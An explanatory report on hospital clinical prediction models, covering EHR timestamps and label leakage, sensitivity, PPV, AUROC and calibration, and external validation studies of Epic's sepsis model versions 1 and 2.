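# Safety and reliability of clinical prediction models in hospitals: calibration drift, data leakage and external validation

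## What is a hospital prediction model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop it. Traditional models are mostly regression equations. Newer ones increasingly come from machine learning, where a program fits a more flexible formula to a large number of past cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the same performance measures to both kinds.

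*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual prediction targets in hospitals, including death, length of stay, readmission, and acute events such as kidney injury and sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of hospital record software, also offers its customers a "deterioration index", which estimates the chance that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals use such scores. A sepsis alert can prompt staff to give antibiotics and fluids earlier, and a high deterioration score can prompt them to call a rapid response team. False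 alarms can lead to needless tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and staff who stop paying attention to alerts.

### What enters the record, and when

These models use data from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital patient record. The information in a patient's EHR depends heavily on when one looks.

Suppose a woman comes to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Doctors find appendicitis and operate. Two days later she goes into septic shock. She spends a week in intensive care, recovers and goes home. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which the patient dies. MIMIC-IV, a public research database, gives a good idea of the records a stay like hers produces. It draws on records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for the years 2008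 to 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*).

A patient's record begins with administrative data, including her age, insurance and arrival time. Each time she moves, such as from the emergency department to surgery or from surgery to intensive care, the hospital records the time of the transfer. Doctors order drugs, scans and blood tests, and the system records the date and time of each order. Nurses chart her pulse, temperature and blood pressure, far more often in intensive care than on the ward. The intensive care system records both when each measurement applied and when staff validated it. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug's package, so the record shows what the patient received as well as what a doctor prescribed. Radiologists add their reports, and a physician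 writes a discharge summary covering the whole stay.

Albu and colleagues list several timestamps for a single blood test: the order, the planned collection, the actual collection, the preliminary result and the final, validated result. A positive result from a test for bacteria in the blood often reaches the laboratory system more than a day after the nurse drew the sample. The result describes the patient's condition when the sample was drawn, but the staff treating her at that time did not have it.

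Diagnosis codes usually come last. After the patient has gone home, trained coders read the signed notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), up to 39 per stay at the Boston hospital, which uses them for billing. In the Canadian province of Alberta, hospitals must submit each month's coded stays by the 21st of the next month, according to *Barriers to data quality resulting from the process of coding health information*. Physicians have no such deadline and sometimes take up to a year to finish a discharge summary, so coders work without it. This probably makes the codes less accurate. In *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, which covers one teaching hospital, coders got 81.4% of records right when the discharge summary was complete and 40.4% when it was not, though the second group had only 52 records.

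Even a correctly assigned code records a conclusion that somebody reached later. The rulebook for American coders, CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), defines the principal diagnosis as the condition "established after study" to be chiefly responsible for the admission. The woman's principal code would therefore be appendicitis, not the abdominal pain she came in with. If her doctors still describe a diagnosis as "probable" or "suspected" when she leaves, hospital coders are required to code it as if it were established, but coders may not do this for outpatients. Codes also miss some diagnoses. In *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic coding for influenza*, the codes identified 93.1% of laboratory-confirmed cases when the test result came back before discharge, and 32.7% when it came back afterwards.

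Administrative data consists of codes, admission and discharge times, and insurance claims, which a hospital keeps to run itself and get paid. Staff enter most of the rest of the record to care for the patient. A researcher who downloads the finished record gets all of this data together, but the diagnosis codes are usually linked only to the stay and have no recorded time.

### From past stays to an alert

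To build a sepsis model, a developer starts with records of thousands of completed hospital stays and chooses a prediction time, when the model must produce its estimate. That might be 24 hours after admission, or every few minutes throughout the stay. Any information already in the system at that time can serve as a predictor, or input. The label is the recorded outcome that the developer trains the model to predict. Predictors and labels need different timestamps. Albu and colleagues advise developers to date a laboratory predictor by when its result became available, but to use the sample's collection time to work out when the illness began.

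Sepsis makes an awkward label. Without a time of onset, a diagnosis code cannot settle whether an alert came before the illness or after it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, instead applied a standard clinical definition, Sepsis-3, to the record. It has two parts:

- Suspected infection means an order for a culture of some body fluid, together with at least two doses of antibiotics, the first of them given between 72 hours before and 24 hours after that order.
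- Organ dysfunction means a change of two or more points on a standard organ-failure score, between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection.

The label dates the onset of sepsis to when the patient first meets both criteria. It excludes patients, however ill, unless clinicians cultured and treated their infection.

Training then means finding the formula that best fits predictors to labels. In logistic regression, the traditional method, the formula is

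risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

Each x is a predictor, such as age or heart rate, and each b is a weight. The computer calculates the weights that bring the predicted risks as close as possible to what happened in the training stays. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, was a regression of this type. The second, from 2022, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, its predictors include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures.

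A flexible formula can fit quirks of the training stays that will never recur, so the developer tests it on stays held back from training. Ramadan and colleagues, for example, split the Boston records by admission date into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test, and excluded training patients from the tuning and test sets. This is internal validation, because the test patients come from the same population as the training patients.

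On the ward, a new laboratory result or a timer triggers a prediction. The EHR software gathers the patient's current data, passes it to the model, and gets a score back. Albu and colleagues stress that the hospital has to extract and prepare the live data exactly as the developer prepared the training data. The Epic model produces a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. The hospital sets a threshold, and the model raises an alert when a score exceeds it.

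Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alarms, and no statistical method removes that trade-off. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice of threshold should depend on medical consequences. If staff act on every predicted risk of 10% or more, they accept up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. Whether that is sensible depends on how harmful the intervention is and how harmful a missed case would be.

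### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Four counts describe how a model performs at a given threshold: true cases flagged, true cases missed, false alerts, and patients without the outcome who were not flagged. These counts are used to calculate three ratios. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome that it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, which nurses experience as how often an alert is right.

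In 1,000 hospital stays, 30 of them with sepsis, a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% would flag 18 of the 30 cases. It would also flag 10% of the other 970 stays, which is 97 false alerts. At a hospital where only 10 stays in 1,000 involve sepsis, the same model would flag 6 cases and produce 99 false alerts if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

| | 30 cases in 1,000 stays | 10 cases in 1,000 stays |
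|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 18 | 6 |
| True cases missed | 12 | 4 |
| False alerts | 97 | 99 |
| All alerts | 115 | 105 |
| PPV | 16% | 6% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns. The PPV falls by almost two thirds because there are fewer cases to find and slightly more people to raise false alarms about. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

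where prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of stays with the outcome. Most of what hospitals want to predict is uncommon, so a specificity that sounds high can still leave most alerts false. Here it is about five in six, even in the first hospital.

These numbers are close to real ones. Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model at four American health systems, where 3.3% of stays overall met the sepsis criteria, and compared the sites at the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity. At Oregon Health & Science University, the model had a specificity of 88% and a PPV of 26%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it had a higher specificity, 96%, but a lower PPV, 20%, because the base rate was lower. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the stays analyzed in Cleveland, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

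Accuracy, the share of all stays that the model classifies correctly, is close to useless here. The model in the first column classifies 891 of 1,000 stays correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would get 970 right.

The example also counts each stay once, which is called measuring accuracy at the encounter level. A model that runs every 15 minutes produces many scores per stay (93 for the median patient at the University of Michigan, another of the four sites). Counting every score separately, which is called measuring at the prediction level, gives different figures for the same model.

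### AUROC and calibration

All of these ratios change with the threshold. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. With 30 septic stays and 970 others, there are 29,100 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.80 means that the septic patient scores higher in 23,280 of them. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

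The AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, although patients in serious danger would then appear to be safe. They also say that there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. A model can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse.

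### Why a good test result may not hold on the ward

A developer can follow all of these steps, report an AUROC of 0.90, and still give the hospital a model that fails. One cause is leakage, which means training or testing the model on information that would not be available when it must make its prediction, or that already reveals the answer. The first-day record of the woman with appendicitis mentions only unspecified abdominal pain. In Ramadan and colleagues' version of the case, her finished record also has codes for septic shock and cardiac arrest. A model with access to those codes will predict her death very well in a test on past records, but in the hospital it would have to make that prediction while she is alive, before the codes are in her record.

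Differences between hospitals can also make a model less accurate. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, and it can come from the patients or from the way staff work. The second Epic model, for instance, gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a complete blood count is back, and hospitals vary in how quickly they can draw and run one. The usual way to find such problems is external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a different place, period or setting. Developers often skip it. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of models for delirium, a state of acute confusion. Of these, 24 reported discrimination on internal data and 12 on external data.

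The remaining cause is change over time within a single hospital. The Boston hospital introduced its medication barcode system ward by ward between 2014 and 2016, so a predictor built on those scans is missing from earlier stays. American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD in October 2015, and a code for COVID-19 did not exist until 2020. Patients and treatments also change. The model keeps using the weights fitted to the old records unless someone updates it.

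## What happened when outsiders tested a sepsis model used in hundreds of hospitals?

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It came with record software that, by the chief executive's count, covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It is a penalized logistic regression, which means that the fitting program looks for the weights that minimize

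prediction error + λ × (total size of the weights),

where λ sets how heavily large weights count against a formula. A predictor gets a large weight only if it improves the fit a good deal, so the model is less likely to pick up quirks of the training stays. The penalty gives no protection against a predictor that is misleading in the same way throughout the training data.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. For this range, Patel and colleagues cite a model brief that readers can open only through an institution with access to Epic's customer site. The Pew Charitable Trusts noted in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* that when University of Michigan researchers decided to check the model, which their own hospital was using, they could find no published independent validation.

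### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. They counted a case as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis and signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

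At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 843 of those, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic stays (67%). It caught 33%, whereas flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 18%, which is a small improvement for a tool that would interrupt staff in nearly one stay out of five.

The researchers also compared the alerts with what doctors were already doing. Only 183 of the 843 septic patients with alerts had not received timely antibiotics. An alert might have helped these patients most, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

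Epic disputed the findings in a statement to the press. According to Jercich, the company argued that the Michigan threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The figure of 183 is correct, but the objection about the threshold is weaker, because Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would also have missed at least as many septic patients, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

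### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the way Epic had labeled sepsis cases. He told Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic had identified septic patients by whether the hospital billed for sepsis, and that billing habits differ between hospitals and even departments. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when doctors will recognize sepsis, and it cannot learn much from the cases they overlook. Singh's objection was that Epic had answered a different question, one of little clinical interest, not that it had miscalculated.

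Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, which probably made matters worse. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2:00 p.m. and orders antibiotics, a blood culture and a lactate test. The orders enter the record immediately. When the model runs again at 2:15, the score jumps above the threshold because patients on antibiotics were more often septic in the training data. At 2:55 the laboratory results come back, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before 2:55 will record a correct prediction made 40 minutes ahead, even though the doctor had started treatment before the alert appeared. This is a form of leakage, and testing the model on held-back stays does not reveal it, because the same pattern occurs in those stays.

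### Scores before and after clinicians act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tried to measure how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score before a cut-off, and they repeated the analysis with three cut-offs. The latest was discharge, and the next was the time when the patient met the sepsis criteria. The earliest was the time when the patient met those criteria or clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, whichever came first. The researchers treated these orders as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. The score threshold was again 6.

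| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 has no clinical meaning because it includes scores from after the patient became septic. The 0.62 agrees with the earlier Michigan result. When only scores from before any sign of treatment were used, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its PPV was 5%, the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so an alert at that stage did not help staff tell who would become septic.

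In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria, and the median order for antibiotics came 55 minutes before. American hospitals have a particular reason to act early, because a Medicare quality measure called SEP-1 rewards prompt treatment. The AUROC was 0.61 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the order for fluids, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before the order for a blood culture. The second figure may be lower because doctors order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, and the excluded scores reflect that suspicion.

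Copying doctors is only part of the explanation. Hospitals also have less data of every kind early in a stay. Septic patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. The scoring method may also have put the model at a disadvantage. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, that is about 15 scores against more than 250. The highest of 250 scores will usually exceed the highest of 15 even when two patients are equally ill, which can lower an AUROC, possibly below 0.5.

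To help separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but not clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison model could not copy clinicians' orders, so the additional 0.06 drop in Epic's AUROC is a rough measure of how much copying contributed. More importantly for a hospital, neither model could pick out septic patients before their doctors began to act.

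Version 1's alerts came late elsewhere too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it on about 146,000 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and 31% of those patients had sepsis at some point. But when the researchers required the alert and the sepsis to fall within the same six hours, the PPV was 7.6% and the sensitivity 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes. In a separate test reported by the trade publication EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher, more accurate thresholds. Accuracy also varied between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of nine.

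A late alert may still help patients. MetroHealth, the Cleveland hospital system, compared emergency patients whose clinicians could see Epic's alerts with patients who had usual care. The first group got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of the hospital. Pharmacists also received the alerts, so the alerts could have sped up treatment that a doctor had already decided on. A model that fails Kamran and colleagues' test can therefore still be useful if a hospital is slow to deliver antibiotics rather than slow to recognize sepsis.

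### Version 2

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it the following year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version's label follows the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic also made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it, according to corporate documents obtained for STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. For local training, Epic supplies the list of inputs and the tree model's settings, and the hospital refits the trees to its own past stays. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

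Hospitals have been slow to switch from version 1 to version 2. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published the first multicenter test of version 2, which covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four had trained the model locally.

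| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Septic stays excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

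The four systems kept version 1 running silently, which allows the fairest available comparison of the two versions on the same patients. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold.

The second row of the table probably shows the most encouraging result. Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, compared with 0.15 for version 1 in the similar test by Kamran and colleagues. Among the septic patients whom version 2 detected, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site.

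The thresholds are less encouraging, because a score of 20 means different things in different hospitals, even after local training. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch well under 60% of its septic patients. If Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more than 60% but get many more false alerts. The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two sites that consisted only of a large academic referral center, where patients are more complicated and sepsis tends to start later.

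The 60% figure also excludes patients who became septic in the first hour, before a blood count was back, because version 2 cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients accounted for 30% of all septic stays. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of the total.

The design also has a circularity, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians saw version 2's alerts during the study, and an alert may prompt them to order the culture and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 requires, which could turn a false alarm into a "correct" prediction. The researchers found no significant change in how common sepsis was at any site after the switch to version 2. That makes a large distortion unlikely, though all four systems had already been using alerts from version 1.

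### One set of scores, three definitions of sepsis

A test that avoids this circularity came two months later. Dutta and colleagues, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing the scores to anyone. They then compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis:

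- Sepsis-3, which most researchers use and on which the hospitals had trained the model. Here the clock starts at the first culture or antibiotic.
- SEP-1, the basis of Medicare's quality measure. It requires organ dysfunction together with at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse.
- Adult Sepsis Event, CDC's definition for tracking sepsis nationally. It is stricter about infection and requires a sustained course of antibiotics.

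| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The AUPRC, or area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. For a useless model it equals the base rate. The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but its AUPRC is highest under Sepsis-3, mainly because the base rates differ. Sepsis-3 labels more than twice as many patients septic as SEP-1 does, so any given alert is more likely to count as correct. The AUPRC is about 13 times the base rate for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for Adult Sepsis Event, which ranks the three definitions in the same order as the AUROC does.

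The timing of onset may also matter. Median sepsis onset was 5.8 hours after arrival under SEP-1 and 1.7 hours under Adult Sepsis Event. A later onset leaves more time for abnormal results to reach the model before the researchers stop counting its scores.

The mix of patients affects the AUROC at least as much as the definition does. In this study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients and used a different definition, so comparing its 0.63 with the 0.89 here would greatly exaggerate how much the model has improved.

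Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of scores from before treatment. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. When the cutoff was the first lactate order instead, the AUROC fell to 0.75, although the AUPRC rose to 0.38. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognized sepsis. That conclusion seems a little generous given the lactate result, but 0.75 is still far higher than any AUROC version 1 achieved at that stage.

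### Counting stays or counting predictions

All of the AUROCs for version 2 so far are at the encounter level, with one result per visit. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs for the same data at both the encounter level and the level of individual predictions. The data covered 31,951 encounters, 3.3% of them with sepsis, at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, where version 2 was running silently and without local training. The AUROC was 0.86 at the encounter level and 0.62 at the prediction level.

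For the encounter-level figure, the researchers used each septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. For the prediction-level figure, they checked every patient hourly, starting two hours after admission. At each check, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

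The two methods give different results for, say, a patient who becomes septic 80 hours after admission and whose score is above the threshold at the hourly checks from hour 5 to hour 10 and again from hour 76 to hour 79. (For simplicity, this example uses only the score at the time of each check.) At the encounter level, she counts as one true case that the model caught. At the prediction level, the six early alerts are false because sepsis did not follow within eight hours. The model should also have alerted at all eight checks from hour 72 to hour 79, but it did so only at the last four. Its prediction-level PPV for this patient is therefore 40% (4 of 10 alerts), and its sensitivity is 50% (4 of 8 checks).

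Several things make the encounter-level figure higher:

1. The researcher picks the septic patient's score with hindsight. Only someone who already knows that sepsis began at hour 80 can look for the highest score between hours 72 and 80. A nurse at hour 6 has no such window.
2. False alerts in patients who later become septic disappear from the count, as the six early ones did here.
3. Patients without sepsis have few chances to set off a false alert, because most of them leave quickly. Their median stay at Tufts was 4.7 hours, or about 19 scores. The median for septic patients was 6.8 days.
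4. The encounter-level AUROC compares everyone with everyone, including people who went home from the emergency department after a few hours. The hourly AUROC compares only patients who are still there at the same hour, and after the first day those are mostly people ill enough to need a bed.

Short stays raised the model's encounter-level AUROC at Tufts, and long stays among patients without sepsis probably lowered it in Kamran and colleagues' study. The measure therefore depends partly on how long patients stay, regardless of how well the model recognizes sepsis.

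False alarms are also much more frequent when each prediction is counted separately. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found a PPV of 14.5% at the encounter level, or six false alerts for every true one. At the prediction level, the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found similarly that, with a 12-hour window, staff at their four sites would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

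The AUROC fell less in the other studies. At the prediction level, using the same 12-hour window, it was 0.81 to 0.85 at three of Wong and colleagues' sites and 0.75 at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an 8-hour window. Tufts used the model without local training, which may explain part of the difference. The Tufts hour-by-hour comparison is probably also a harder test. No one has yet applied the Tufts method to a locally trained model, so 0.62 is best read as a low estimate for version 2.

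The right level depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If staff put a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay after the first alert, the encounter level is a reasonable guide. Wong and colleagues found that staff would need to evaluate only four to eight alerts per case when the window was the whole stay. If a nurse has to stop and reassess the patient at each alert, the prediction level is closer to what the nurse will experience.

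### What muting does

A patient whose score stays high could set off a new alert every 15 minutes, so many hospitals mute alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, although the positive predictive value remained low.

Tuttle and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours in the Tufts data lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, which is almost chance. Their explanation is that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off false alerts earlier in the stay, so muting hides alerts most often in the patients who are most likely to need them. Suppose a patient has a false alert at hour 70 and staff mute the system until hour 78. If she starts to worsen at hour 74 and becomes septic at hour 79, staff will get no further alert until an hour before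 onset.

This result probably overstates the harm in practice, because staff who received the alert at hour 70 may have been watching the patient more closely ever since, and the calculation does not account for that. Still, it shows that a hospital that tests the raw scores and then adds a muting rule has not tested the system its nurses will use.

### The pooled review and Epic's reply

In March 2026 Patel and colleagues published a review in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* that pooled outside tests of Epic's prediction models. For the sepsis model, three studies with a total of 922,754 patients gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, which is entirely above that interval. Epic's figures were also higher than the pooled results for its readmission model (0.73 against 0.70) and its end-of-life model (0.89 against 0.76).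 For the deterioration index, the pooled AUROC of 0.79 was close to Epic's 0.80.

The review's pooled AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis is a poor forecast for any particular hospital, because 99.7% of the variation in results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance. Two of the three pooled studies are the Michigan ones, which cover overlapping periods at the same hospital, so many stays count twice. For Kamran and colleagues, the review used the AUROC of 0.62 rather than the 0.47 from before treatment.

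All three studies tested version 1. An Epic spokesperson made a similar point in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, saying that the review consisted largely of studies of first-generation models. The spokesperson added that the current sepsis model can be trained locally and that outside researchers had since validated it at four health systems. Epic also said it already advises customers to validate and customize its models locally.

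Epic is right that the review provides little information about version 2. But in the validation Epic cites, Wong and colleagues found that accuracy still varied widely between sites after local training and that at least three quarters of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The review also still applies to the many organizations that were using version 1 in 2025.

Version 2 is clearly better at ranking patients, and it can identify many septic patients before their doctors order anything, which version 1 could not do at Michigan. False alarms are still a problem. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV never rose above 50%, even at thresholds so high that few patients reached them. None of these studies of version 2 measured deaths or other outcomes, so it is also unclear whether it helps patients. A before-and-after study of version 1 found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital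 introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues give that result little weight because the study identified septic patients from billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment has not improved.

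## When can a predicted risk be taken at face value?

A hospital can use a sepsis score without reading it as a probability, because staff only need to know whether it is above the threshold. Other decisions depend on the number itself. A surgeon relies on the model's calibration when telling a patient that she has a 4% chance of dying, and so does a manager who adds up predicted risks to estimate how many intensive care beds next week's operations will need.

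Researchers often fail to check calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that machine-learning studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, and that some studies claiming external validation also omit it.

### Why good ranking is not enough

Suppose 200 patients are waiting for major surgery. A model gives 100 of them a 20% risk of needing intensive care afterwards and the other 100 a 60% risk. Later, 20 patients in the first group and 60 in the second do need it, so the model is well calibrated.

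Pairing each of the 80 patients who needed intensive care with each of the 120 who did not gives 9,600 pairs. The patient who needed intensive care has the higher predicted risk in 4,800 pairs, and the two patients have the same predicted risk in another 4,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71.

Halving every prediction, to 10% and 30%, doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so the AUROC is still 0.71. But the model now predicts 40 intensive care patients when the hospital gets 80. If the hospital reserves a bed for anyone with a predicted risk of at least one in three, it reserves 100 beds with the original predictions and none with the halved ones.

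A model can rank patients perfectly and still predict their risks inaccurately. For example, a model that gave a 2% risk to everyone who went on to need intensive care, and 1% to everyone else, would have an AUROC of 1.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. In a test on 2 million patients, NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 selected 110.

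### The average and the spread

The most lenient test is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), which is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the sum of all predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimated risk overall. For the halved model, the ratio is 80 / 40, or 2.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In a later test on 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumor, which was 23% more than the model predicted (an O:E ratio of 1.23). A ratio of 1 would have proved little, because a model that gave every surgical patient in the example above the same 40% risk would have a ratio of exactly 1 and be no help in choosing who gets a bed.

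The next test fits a small logistic regression to the model's own predictions:

logit(P(Y=1)) = a + b·logit(p)

Here p is the predicted risk, Y=1 means the outcome occurred, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. Statisticians usually fit this equation twice. First they hold b at 1 and estimate a, the calibration intercept, which should be 0. Then they let both vary and estimate b, the calibration slope, which should be 1.

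With b held at 1, the intercept a multiplies every patient's predicted odds by e^a. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.25. A woman with a predicted risk of 10% has odds of 0.11, which become 0.25, a risk of 20%. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 69%. The O:E ratio is much smaller than 2.25 because a risk that is already high has little room to rise.

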